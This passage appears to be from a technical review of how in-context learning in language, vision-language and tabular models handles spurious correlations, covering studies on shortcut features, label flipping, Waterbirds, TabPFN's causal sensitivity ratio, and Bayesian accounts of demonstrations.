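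The punctuation result is surprising even if the model strongly favored sentiment beforehand. In the disambiguating prompts, a rule based on punctuation fits all 16 demonstrations and a rule based on sentiment fits only eight. Someone who started out thinking the sentiment rule a million times more likely, and who allowed that one label in ten may be wrong, would still switch to punctuation. Each of the eight counterexamples multiplies the odds of the punctuation rule by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so together they multiply the odds by about 43 million. Yet text-davinci-002 followed sentiment 98% of the time. Either it gave the counterexamples far too little weight or it never properly evaluated the punctuation rule.

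The same kind of counterexamples had more effect on the base model. It followed punctuation 26.9% of the time, and across all the features that competed with sentiment it averaged 53.6%, compared with 39.6% for text-davinci-002. Whatever made the newer model better at standard tasks may also have made it worse at learning unusual ones.

### Following what the demonstrations are about

Prior knowledge can also affect how a model interprets the demonstrations themselves. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, news articles to sort into world, sports, business and technology. They wrote several prompts that had the same labels in the same order, but whose articles leaned towards different subjects. For example, one demonstration labelled "world" was about an investment conference in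 Vietnam.

The test query was an article about violent video games, and the right answer was "technology". GPT-J answered "business" after the demonstrations that leaned towards business and "sports" after those that leaned towards sports. Jang and colleagues then measured the average probability of each label over 100 articles, 25 from each category:

| Prompt leans towards | "Business" | "Sports" | "World" | "Technology" |
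|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | **0.34** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Sports | 0.28 | **0.30** | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| World | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.26** | 0.21 |
| Technology | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 | **0.28** |

In every row, the highest probability belongs to the subject the demonstrations leaned towards. The effect is modest and there is only one prompt for each subject, but the pattern suggests that GPT-J responded to the articles' subjects as well as their labels. Jang and colleagues call this the "Demonstration Shortcut". The name is slightly confusing, because the model relies on associations from training instead of learning the link between inputs and labels.

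Their remedy, In-Context Calibration, estimates the lean and divides it out. It removes each demonstration's label in turn and has the model predict it from the remaining demonstrations, first with the text intact and then with its words shuffled. The average of these predictions is an estimate of how much the prompt favours each label. The final score is:

score of a label = (its probability for the query) ÷ (its average probability over the demonstrations)

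Suppose a query gets 0.34 for "business" and 0.28 for "technology", while the averages over the demonstrations are 0.40 and 0.20. Dividing each value by its average gives scores of 0.85 and 1.40, so the answer changes from "business" to "technology".

On 27 datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt, this correction raised GPT-J's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) from 0.48 to 0.60. Jang and colleagues also replaced the label names with arbitrary numbers, which forces a model to learn the mapping from the demonstrations. In that test, the correction raised the score from 0.40 to 0.49. GPT-J had apparently learned more about the mapping than its uncorrected answers showed.

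This method is unlikely to help a model that relies on the wrong feature. It divides by the same numbers for every query, so it can correct a general bias towards "waterbird" but can't make the model rely on the bird instead of the water.

### Labels that contradict their meaning

A harsher test is to flip the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and vice versa. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) did this with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correctly labelled demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly. When the eight demonstrations had flipped labels, 47.4% of its answers matched the true sentiment and the other 52.6% matched the flipped labels.

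Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot override what their labels mean, partly because the "semantic override rate" was zero in every test. But this rate could only be zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can do that. The accuracy figures are more informative, and place the model about halfway between following its prior and following its prompt. One flipped demonstration lowered its accuracy on sentiment by only 5 to 10 points, but eight, the most tested, lowered it by more than 40, so the demonstrations clearly had an effect.

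Demonstrations with flipped labels contradict a prior outright, so they are stronger evidence against it than a fully confounded context is. Since a prior can persist at least halfway after eight contradictions, it is more plausible that the prior decides the outcome when nothing contradicts it.

### Preferences from images and from text

Vision-language models also have such preferences, which depend on whether the examples are pictures or written descriptions. Suppose a prompt introduces the made-up word "dax" with examples that are all red cubes. The word could mean "red" or "cube", and asking the model whether a blue cube is a dax would show which meaning it had chosen. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, tested both formats in three experiments on such ambiguities, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude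 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini.

The models generally favoured shape over colour, more strongly with pictures than with text. With text, they also tended to favour whichever property the description named first. The size of these effects varied between models and experiments, and an odd-one-out task produced exceptions.

A preference that changes with word order is hardly a fixed prior about what "dax" should mean. It also makes results from one kind of input hard to apply to another. For example, a model that ignores a spurious feature in written descriptions of birds might still use it in photographs of the same birds.

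Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested how readily models adopt a new name for an object. They put one picture with a made-up name among four other captioned pictures, then asked for the best description of an altered version of the object. All five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the made-up name least when the object was familiar, such as a chair, and most when it resembled nothing in the real world. This fits the view that prior knowledge interferes with learning from the prompt. But "chair" is arguably still the best description of a chair, so the models may have learned the new name and ranked the old one higher.

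### Shortcuts without any demonstrations

If preferences come from training, some shortcuts should appear before the model is given any demonstrations. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) searches for them automatically. For an object such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 lists things that often appear near it, such as a road. An object detector then ranks photographs of hydrants by how clearly each of those things is present. The researchers ask the model under test whether it sees a hydrant. The difference in its accuracy between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked photographs is the spurious gap. They repeat this for every item on the list and keep the largest gap.

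Llama-3.2 recognized 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. Averaged over 79 kinds of object in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 88.0% with the strongest cue to 67.6% without it. Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026, fell from 96.9% to 86.4%. Misleading cues also made models report objects that weren't there. Qwen3.5 did so in 6.8% of photographs with such a cue and 0.3% of those without one.

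Keeping the largest gap from a long list inflates the result, for the same reason that the minimum over several small groups is too low. To measure the inflation, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the photographs at random 16 times and kept the largest gap. On COCO this gave 10.6 points for GPT-4o mini, about half of the 20.4 they had found with real cues. For the four models they checked this way, the gaps from real cues were roughly 6 to 10 points larger than those from random rankings. On a smaller set of images, Qwen2-VL's gap was 5.9 points, against 5.3 for random rankings, which is almost no evidence of a shortcut. Photographs without a road may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the hydrant.

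They also ran Waterbirds with no demonstrations. The prompt listed the kinds of bird that count as waterbirds and asked whether the image contained one. These are the accuracies by group, in percent:

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6 | 81.4 | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA | 59.3 | 13.2 | 77.4 | 99.8 |
| Llama | 94.3 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 70.9 |

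Every model classified both kinds of bird less accurately on the unusual background, by between 13 and 46 points, although no prompt had shown the models that waterbirds appear on water. The worst group was waterbirds on land for LLaVA, which often answers "no", and landbirds on water for the other two models. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the pasted images look unnatural, which may cause some of the errors. But birds in all four groups are pasted, so the unnatural look alone would not easily explain why accuracy was always lower on the unusual background.

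Warning the models about misleading cues did not eliminate the gap. When the prompt named an object's strongest cue and said it might mislead, Llama's gap shrank from 10.4 to 9.6 points, but Qwen2-VL's grew from 6.2 to 8.1. One reason may be that part of the bias arises before the language model is involved. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers, and found gaps of a similar average size.

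A warning worked better in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, which asked GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering. The model's accuracy on synthetic images with a misleading cue rose from 42.9% to 58.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary images was still about 20 points higher.

### When the preferred feature is the wrong one

This view explains why models ignore some perfectly predictive shortcuts, which the copying view does not. Given 16 demonstrations in which the final punctuation mark predicted every label, GPT-3 still followed sentiment. Tang and colleagues' models, by contrast, relied on a trigger sentence after only a few demonstrations. Both the models and the shortcuts differed between the two tests, and a repeated sentence with no other purpose is perhaps easier to connect with a label than an exclamation mark, which reviews contain for many reasons.

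However, this view risks fitting any result, because one can say afterwards that the model's prior favoured whichever feature it used, core or shortcut. To avoid this circularity, a tester has to measure the preference separately, for example with zero-shot scores by group, and then use it to predict what the model will do with a new prompt.

Preferences also differ between models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models prompts in which a nearby demonstration suggested one answer and the rule behind the whole prompt suggested another. About a third of the models tended to copy the nearby answer, a few showed no clear tendency, and the rest tended to give the answer that followed the rule.

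The view's most important prediction is that prior knowledge will cause errors whenever the user wants something unusual. For example, a company might want to sort customer emails by product but write a prompt in which, by accident, every email about phones is a complaint and every email about laptops is praise. A model with GPT-3's preferences would sort them by sentiment. It would misclassify nearly every happy email about a phone, and the company would not notice until it received one. Adding more emails with the same accidental pattern would not help, because they would also fit both rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) similarly found that ambiguous demonstrations gave lower accuracy than demonstrations that identified the rule, and that the gap generally grew as the number of demonstrations increased from two to eight.

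The company could fix its prompt by naming the labels "phone" and "laptop" or by including a few examples from happy phone customers, since either kind of change made GPT-3 switch almost completely from sentiment to topic. This contradicts the stronger claim that priors win whatever the demonstrations contain. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also contradicts it for newer vision-language models. Balanced demonstrations raised one large model's accuracy by 27.2 points on images that conflicted with its training priors.

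## The view that a longer context entrenches the shortcut

In a fully confounded context, extra demonstrations favour neither rule. But when the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, a learner that uses both features predicts better on data like its context. A longer context makes it clearer that the spurious feature helps. Vlontzos and colleagues make this argument for models that learn in context from tables of data.

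The best-known model of this kind is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained it on around 100 million artificial datasets, each generated by a different random causal model. They hid some of the labels in each dataset, and the network learned to predict them from the labelled rows. On a real table, TabPFN takes the labelled rows as its context and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. Its predictions approximate Bayesian inference with the collection of artificial datasets as the prior.

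### A hidden cause behind both signals

The set-up formalises the earlier example of the hospital equipment. Each patient has a causal signal C (true state of health), a spurious signal S (the distortion from the equipment) and an outcome Y (recovery). A hidden factor U, such as demographics, affects both S and Y:

```
S = β_S × U + noise + the hospital's own offset
Y = β_C × C + β_Y × U + noise
```

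The model's inputs are two columns, C and α × S, where α sets the scale of the spurious column. The inputs don't include U or any indication of which column is causal. The equipment has no effect on recovery, so recalibrating it would not help any patient. But within one hospital, S correlates with Y because U affects both. C and S are uncorrelated.

### Deriving the weights

Vlontzos and colleagues prove their result for ridge regression, which they treat as a simple in-context learner because it computes new weights from each set of labelled rows. Ridge regression gives each column one weight and chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

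Suppose that C and S each have a variance of 1 within a hospital. The derivation then has three steps.

1. The causal column has variance 1 and the spurious column has variance α². The covariance between them is 0.
2. The covariance of C with the outcome is β_C, which we can call ρ_C. The covariance of S with the outcome is β_S × β_Y, because U is all they share. Call this ρ_S. For the column α × S, the covariance is α × ρ_S.
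3. As the columns are uncorrelated, ridge regression sets each weight separately, to the column's covariance with the outcome divided by its variance plus λ.

This gives:

weight on the causal column = ρ_C ÷ (1 + λ)

weight on the spurious column = α × ρ_S ÷ (α² + λ)

The second weight is zero only if ρ_S is zero. A larger penalty shrinks both weights but never removes the spurious one.

With α = 1, a tiny penalty, ρ_C = 0.3 and ρ_S = 0.7, the weights are about 0.3 and 0.7. A patient in good health (C = 1) with a low equipment reading (S = −1) gets a prediction of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, or below-average recovery. This is sensible within the hospital, where a low reading indicates demographics associated with poor recovery. If the outcome also has variance 1, health alone explains 9% of the variation in recovery, and health and the equipment reading together explain 58%. But at a new hospital whose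 equipment reads 1.5 units higher for everyone, every prediction rises by 1.05 even though the patients are no healthier.

### The causal sensitivity ratio

To measure how much a model relies on S, Vlontzos and colleagues take a query, replace its spurious value with one from another hospital, and record how far the prediction moves. They then do the same with the causal value. The causal sensitivity ratio is:

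ratio = (average movement when S is swapped) ÷ (average movement when C is swapped)

A model that ignores S scores 0, and a score above 1 means that swapping S moves the predictions more than swapping C. For ridge regression, each movement is the weight times the change in the column, so the ratio has a closed form:

ratio = [α² ÷ (α² + λ)] × (ρ_S ÷ ρ_C) × (1 + λ) × κ

The last factor, κ, is the average size of a swap in S relative to a swap in C. It exceeds 1 when the hospitals' offsets differ, because the replacement value of S then tends to be further from the original. These experiments use an offset difference of 1.5, which gives a κ of about 1.516.

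When α = 1, the terms with λ cancel. Correlations of 0.7 and 0.3 then give (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × 1.516, or 3.54. Ridge regression on 300 simulated patients gave 3.56, and increasing λ from 0.0001 to 2 raised this only to 3.65.

Because of κ, a model that weights the two signals equally scores about 1.5, so a ratio slightly above 1 doesn't show that a model relies more on the spurious signal.

The close match also depends on α being 1. At α = 0.5 and α = 2 the formula still gives about 3.5, but the measured ratios were 2.15 and 6.51. Vlontzos and colleagues count this rise as support for their theory, but the theory predicts a rise of less than half a percent between those two values. The proof also covers only one causal and one spurious column, while the experiments had three of each and four pure-noise columns. The formula better predicts the effect of the correlations. Across 16 combinations with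 α = 1, the measured ratio rose almost linearly with ρ_S ÷ ρ_C (correlation 0.997 for ridge regression and 0.979 for TabPFN).

### What a longer context changes

Ridge regression estimates the covariances from the rows in its context. As rows are added, each estimate approaches its true value, which for the spurious signal is ρ_S, not zero. Extra patients from the same hospital therefore reduce sampling noise but not confounding. A weight of 0.7 is also consistent with some patients having high readings and recovering badly, so those cases don't refute it.

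This argument shows that reliance on the spurious signal persists, not that it grows. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula at all. The evidence for growth comes from the simulations, where Vlontzos and colleagues varied the context size with α = 1. Here are the causal sensitivity ratios:

| Labelled examples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong spurious signal, ridge | 2.00 | 2.87 | 3.27 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
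| Strong spurious signal, TabPFN | 3.14 | | | | | 4.95 |
| Equal signals, ridge | 1.76 | 1.80 | 1.69 | 1.78 | 1.72 | 1.70 |
| Weak spurious signal, ridge | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Weak spurious signal, TabPFN | 0.86 | | | | | 0.60 |

A longer context raised the ratio by 74% when the spurious signal was stronger and lowered it by 28% when that signal was weaker. Vlontzos and colleagues conclude that more context makes a model rely more on whichever signal is stronger.

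Sampling noise would produce the same pattern. With 16 patients and ten columns, chance strongly affects every weight. If the weights were pure noise, they would be of similar size on average, and the ratio would be near 1.5 regardless of the true correlations. At 16 examples, all three ridge ratios are closer to 1.5 than the strong and weak cases are with more examples, and they spread out as the noise fades. If noise explains the pattern, more data gives the learner a better estimate of weights that were wrong for the new hospital from the start, rather than entrenching the shortcut.

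The ridge ratios also level off near 128 examples, so for this learner the entrenchment happens between a handful of examples and about a hundred. TabPFN's curve is harder to judge because it has only two points. A separate experiment with the same correlations and 300 examples gave a ratio of 5.78, higher than the 4.95 at 512, so either TabPFN's reliance peaks before 512 examples or the figures vary a lot between runs.

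Vlontzos and colleagues also argue that more capable models are more vulnerable, because TabPFN's 5.78 is well above ridge regression's 3.56. But TabPFN had the higher ratio in only 15 of the 64 settings, and in the median setting its ratio was 0.15 lower. It was more vulnerable mainly where the spurious signal was strong, and its ratio was higher there even at α = 0.1 (1.28 against 1.00).

### Changing the context instead of lengthening it

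If more examples from one hospital can't remove the weight on the spurious feature, the context has to contain something else. Vlontzos and colleagues tried two remedies that don't change the model.

The first, environment stratification, fills the context with equal numbers of patients from each training hospital. The second, S-swap, adds a copy of each patient's record with spurious values from another hospital but the same health values and outcome. In these copies, the equipment reading no longer predicts recovery. Stratification requires only a record of which hospital each patient came from, but S-swap also requires knowing or estimating which columns are spurious.

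They tested both with the strong spurious signal and measured the root-mean-square error of the predictions at hospitals that were not in the context.

| Context | Ridge: ratio | Ridge: error | TabPFN: ratio | TabPFN: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.56 | 5.15 | 5.78 | 3.49 |
| Stratified by hospital | 1.27 | 3.45 | 2.17 | 3.18 |
| S-swap | 0.93 | 3.39 | 0.07 | 3.54 |

Stratification lowered both the ratio and the error for both models because pooling hospitals with different offsets adds variance to S without adding covariance with the outcome, which makes the reading a poorer guide to recovery. If the offsets have a variance of 2.25, their average in these simulations, the total variance of S is 3.25 and its weight in the formula falls from 0.7 to about 0.22. The predicted ratio then falls from 3.54 to 1.09, not far from the measured 1.27.

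However, it is unclear how the baseline contexts were drawn. Vlontzos and colleagues describe the standard context as 64 patients drawn at random from all the training hospitals. Such a draw would already include roughly a third from each of the three hospitals, so stratifying it should change little. Yet the standard ratios match those from their earlier 300-patient experiment to three decimal places, and that experiment drew each context from a single hospital. The improvement therefore probably comes from mixing hospitals at all rather than from balancing them exactly.

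S-swap cut TabPFN's ratio by 98.8%. TabPFN still responded to its inputs, since the average movement from swapping the health values rose from 0.144 to 1.347. However, its error at new hospitals rose slightly, and stratification gave it a lower error than S-swap did in all five settings that Vlontzos and colleagues tried.

They also saw the ratio rise by 12% while the error fell by 26% when they added copies of the true health values and outcomes to the ridge context. With standard contexts, TabPFN had a higher ratio than ridge regression but a much lower error. Across all settings, the ratio tends to rise with the loss of accuracy at new hospitals (the correlation is about 0.8 for each model), but it can't replace measuring accuracy.

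The ratio measures how far predictions move, not whether they are correct, and the simulated outcome is a number, with no labels or groups from which to calculate worst-group accuracy. An increase in the ratio from 2.00 to 3.48 suggests that predictions will get worse for patients whose equipment reading is misleading, but we can't use it to calculate how many points worst-group accuracy would fall.

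The remedies had mixed results on real measurements too. Vlontzos and colleagues used 16,382 human pancreas cells measured with five sequencing technologies, and treated each technology as an environment. They estimated the spurious part of the data as the patterns that varied more between technologies than between cell types. S-swap cut the ratio from 3.42 to 0.38 but raised the error on new technologies from 1.74 to 9.12. Stratification barely changed the ratio, to 3.40, and lowered the error slightly, to 1.64.

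They attribute the larger error to swapped cells that don't resemble anything a real technology would produce. The way they built the outcome may be just as important. The outcome was the activity of the insulin gene plus half of one of the technology patterns, so that pattern directly helped determine the outcome on both old and new technologies. A model that learned to ignore the pattern was bound to do worse. In the hospital simulation, by contrast, the spurious signal has no effect on recovery.

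### When the core feature settles the label

In the hospital simulation, the equipment reading helps predict recovery even when the patient's exact state of health is known, because the reading carries information about U. This is not true of Waterbirds, where the background adds nothing once the kind of bird is known.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call these two cases partially and fully informative invariant features. A feature is invariant if its relationship to the label is the same in every environment. They put most human-labelled datasets in the fully informative category, since people label the animal and ignore the scenery. An exception is a photograph so blurred that the person labelling it has to guess from the background.

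The same ridge regression behaves differently in the fully informative case. Suppose one column gives the bird exactly (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird), another gives the background in the same way, and the two kinds of bird are equally common. If bird and background agree in 95% of examples, the background has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, stronger than the equipment reading's 0.7. But the bird and background are now correlated with each other, and ridge regression accounts for this by putting nearly all the weight on the bird. With λ = 0.001 and plenty of data, the weights are 0.995 on the bird and 0.005 on the background. If the two always agree, ridge regression gives each a weight of about 0.5, and more such examples never change that.

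So the claim that a longer context can't remove the shortcut does not apply to a task where bird and background are mostly correlated, at least when the learner's input includes a feature that identifies the bird without error. A model that has to recognize the bird in a picture may make mistakes, and the background then becomes useful again. Ahuja and colleagues also warn that a model can rely on the spurious feature even when the other features are fully informative about the label. Many classifiers that put some weight on the spurious feature make no errors on the training data, so ordinary training does not rule them out.

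An experiment on TabPFN gives some support to this distinction. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) added an artificial column to four real datasets. In the context, the column averaged 1 for rows with the label 1 and 0 for the others. In the test data, they changed the average for label 1 to −1 and kept it at 0 for the others. They gave TabPFN up to 5,000 labelled rows. The table shows how many predictions stayed the same and how accurate TabPFN was after the change.

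| Dataset | TabPFN: predictions unchanged | Logistic regression: predictions unchanged | TabPFN: accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 87% | 51% | 87% |
| Bank customers | 97% | 93% | 97% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 82% | 82% | 75% |
| Law students | 27% | 25% | 21% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations. They treat the law student result as an anomaly and attribute it to severe imbalances in the data. The heart result is impressive, since TabPFN changed only 13% of its predictions while logistic regression changed about half. But using the ordinary columns alone, TabPFN could predict the label with 96% accuracy on the heart data and 99% on the bank data, so the artificial column had little to add.

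TabPFN scored 75% on the census data, but it may have failed on almost everyone the change affected. The change affected only people with the label 1, a high income, who make up about 24% of that dataset. A model that got all of them wrong and everyone else right would score 76%. The same failure would explain the law result if most of those students have the label 1. Separate accuracies for the two labels would show whether this happened.

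### Learners that are not ridge regression

Vlontzos and colleagues state that their proof covers only ridge regression. They acknowledge that a nonlinear learner could in principle infer how the environments differ and avoid the shortcut, though they saw no sign of this in TabPFN.

A transformer can correct for hidden confounding if it has the right information and training. Under such confounding, ordinary least squares gives biased weights however large the sample. Economists usually correct this bias with an instrument, a variable that shifts the confounded column but has no connection to the hidden cause. They first predict the confounded column from the instrument, then fit the outcome to that prediction instead of the original column. *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression* (Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai, 2024) proves that a transformer can carry out this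 two-stage procedure on the examples in its context. The transformers trained for this task in the paper matched the standard method.

In the hospital simulation, the hospital would serve as an instrument. Its offset shifts the equipment reading but is unrelated to U or recovery. Hospitals with high readings therefore have no better outcomes on average, and the two-stage method would give the reading a weight near zero. The method requires labelled patients from several hospitals and a model trained to use the differences between them. More patients would then help by making each hospital's average more precise.

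The TabPFN of January 2025 had no such training. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) explains that models of this type train on artificial datasets in which the context and the queries come from the same process. That training rewards a model for using a signal that works in its context. Prior Labs' report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), on a version released in September 2026, describes artificial datasets in which the test rows come from a different group than the context. The new version accepts up to a million rows, compared with 10,000 for the January 2025 version. On a benchmark that includes predictions for unseen groups, such as a new hospital, it beat its predecessor, but carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best on the grouped data. When Prior Labs left out datasets with more than 100,000 rows, the new version matched its best rival on the grouped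 data. These rankings show better predictions for new groups, but they don't show which signals the model used.

Other recent tests confirm that tabular models lose accuracy when the data change, but they don't isolate the effect of context size. *Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including four versions of TabPFN, on people from a different region, from a different income level, or from a population with a different mix of outcomes. Each model's score was the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The loss in this score ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, though one comparison includes some slight gains. The losses were smallest on the dataset with the largest context, more than 37,000 rows, but the kind of change also differed between datasets, so this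 is weak evidence about the effect of the number of examples.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the test closest to the bird-and-background case. They used a pretrained image model to convert the Waterbirds images into columns of numbers, then gave these to TabPFN-2.5 and a rival, TabICL v2. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points when the test birds no longer followed the usual pattern of backgrounds, and the loss grew with the share of minority-group birds in the test. A variant of TabPFN designed for data that change over time did even worse on these images. These are average accuracies at a fixed context size, so they show that the shortcut persists in this kind of model but not whether a longer context would strengthen or weaken it.

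## The view that more examples let the model recover

A long prompt drawn from skewed data will usually contain a few counterexamples to the shortcut. On this view, a model that uses this evidence sensibly stops relying on the shortcut once the prompt contains enough counterexamples, so worst-group accuracy recovers as the prompt grows.

### Two rules and a few counterexamples

Suppose a model is choosing between two rules for labelling pictures of birds. The object rule bases the label on the bird, and the background rule bases it on the scenery. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, each rule gives probability 0.95 to the label it predicts and 0.05 to the other. As in the choice between sentiment and topic, a demonstration that fits both rules, such as a waterbird on water labelled "waterbird", leaves the odds unchanged. A waterbird on land labelled "waterbird" multiplies the odds of the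 object rule by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19.

If the model initially gives the background rule 100 times the probability of the object rule, one counterexample raises the odds in favor of the object rule to 19 to 100, and a second raises them to 361 to 100, or about 3.6 to 1.

The number of counterexamples needed depends on the rate of label errors the model allows for. If that rate were 20%, each counterexample would multiply the odds by only 4, and the model would need four of them. This is reasonable because a single exception in a carelessly labelled dataset may well be a mistake.

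The argument for recovery applies to tasks where the object determines the label. It doesn't cover cases like the hospital simulation, where ridge regression kept using the equipment reading no matter how many patients it was given data on.

### How long the context has to be

If 10% of the available examples come from minority groups, the chance that *n* random demonstrations include no counterexample is 0.9 to the power *n*.

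| Demonstrations | Chance of no counterexample | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 5% |
| 8 | 43% | 19% |
| 16 | 19% | 49% |
| 32 | 3% | 84% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 99% |

If the labels are correct, the last column is also the share of random prompts that would make the model above switch to the object rule. Its accuracy on minority groups, averaged over many prompts, would rise gradually from 5% to 99%, but its accuracy with any single prompt would be either 0% or 100%. An average of 49% at 16 demonstrations can therefore mean that the model gets every minority query right with about half of the prompts and every one wrong with the rest.

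The minority share in Waterbirds is only half as large (5%), so a prompt needs about twice as many demonstrations for the same chance of including a minority example. Waterbirds on land are rarer still, and 32 random training images contain none about 69% of the time. Their absence doesn't matter in the two-rule argument, because a landbird on water is equally good evidence against the background rule. A model that learned about each kind of bird separately would need both kinds of counterexample, and its accuracy on waterbirds on land would probably recover last.

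By this argument, more examples can't help the model recover if none of them is a counterexample to the shortcut. Yet the models that Tang and colleagues tested lost less accuracy to the trigger as their confounded prompts grew from two to eight demonstrations, so a longer prompt evidently does more than provide evidence for or against a rule.

### Do language models weigh evidence this way?

Some theorists describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) summarises a 2022 result about an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of random processes. Given a prompt, the predictor in effect infers which process produced it and continues accordingly. The proof assumes, among other things, that the examples make the processes distinguishable, but the examples in a fully confounded context do not. The paper also notes that the result does not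 cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) compared this account with the behavior of language models. Their belief in a new concept followed an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grew, as one would expect if the examples were slowly overcoming a prior. But the evidence added up more slowly than Bayes' rule implies, with each further example counting for less. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studied how models infer hidden graphs from their prompts, uses a similar model and gives a formula for the number of examples at which a model tips towards a rule:

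tipping point = (−b ÷ γ) to the power 1 ÷ (1 − α)

b is the logarithm of the starting odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α measures how quickly further demonstrations lose their force, with α = 0 for an ideal Bayesian. If the starting odds are a million to one against the object rule (b = −13.8) and every demonstration is a counterexample with the strength calculated above (γ = 2.94, the logarithm of 19), an ideal Bayesian would switch at the fifth demonstration. With α = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the switch would come at the 23rd. Diminishing returns of this kind add the most demonstrations when the prior is strong.

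*Belief or Circuitry?* also proposes that more complex rules start with lower odds. If that holds for images, a shortcut such as "water means waterbird" may start with much higher odds than a rule that requires telling a gull from a crow.

Other tests have found larger departures from Bayes' rule. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) checked for a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the examples carries no information. If the learner generates more examples from its own predictions and adds them to its context, its predictions should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. The language models of the time showed this property over short runs, but their predictions drifted over longer ones.

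In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that answered without reasoning gave probabilities far from the correct ones after only a few pieces of evidence. Reasoning before answering helped a lot, and most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, suggests that such departures depend on the training data and prompt design, so the same model may follow Bayes' rule in one setting but not in another.

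### One demonstration against seven

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested what happens when demonstrations disagree. In one task, models had to work out which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. In the other, they had to match invented words to real concepts. The models could do both tasks with demonstrations but performed at chance without them, so they could not have relied on prior knowledge alone. Jiao and colleagues then changed one demonstration to follow a different rule, such as multiplication when all the others used addition.

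With seven demonstrations of addition and one of multiplication, and the same 5% allowance for errors, Bayes' rule gives odds of 19 to the sixth power, or about 47 million to 1, in favour of addition. An ideal reasoner would almost certainly choose addition. But the four models, which had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, lost 16 points of accuracy on average and up to 58. The losses persisted with eight demonstrations. When the odd demonstration turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, 81% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers and 71% of Llama-3.2-3B's followed that demonstration's rule.

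This result has mixed implications for shortcuts. In a mostly correlated prompt, the lone waterbird on land is the example that distinguishes the object rule from the background shortcut, so a model that gives too much weight to exceptions might drop the shortcut sooner than Bayes' rule would predict. But it would also overreact to a single mislabelled bird. The two tasks also differ in that the object rule fits every correctly labelled bird, while no single operation fits all eight sums.

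The position of the odd demonstration also changed how much accuracy the models lost, although each demonstration carried the same information. So a counterexample might work in one position in a prompt and fail in another. GPT-3, by contrast, reacted too little in the experiment with punctuation marks, where eight counterexamples barely changed its behavior. The arithmetic above shows why counterexamples should help, but it can't be used to predict how many a given model will need.

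Jiao and colleagues also found that both rules were detectable in the activations of the models' early and middle layers, and that a preference between them formed only near the end. In one set of late-layer readings, the odd demonstration lowered the probability of the correct operation from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong one from 0 to 0.22. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the prompt, improved performance by more than 10%. In many of the cases where the models failed to use the correct rule, their activations therefore still represented it.

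### Overcoming a training prior with balanced demonstrations

Wang and colleagues' experiments on vision-language models provide the most direct evidence that demonstrations can stop a model from relying on a shortcut. They asked models about an animal's colour or number of legs, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another. For each question they used ordinary images, in which the usual answer is right, and counterfactual images, in which it is wrong, such as a peacock with three legs or a diamond-shaped stop sign.

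Google's Gemini generated or redrew all the images so that their style would not reveal which were counterfactual and which were ordinary. Two people then labelled each image independently. They accepted only 510 of 936 counterfactual candidates, partly because Gemini often failed to draw the unusual feature clearly. The main benchmark combined these with 650 ordinary images.

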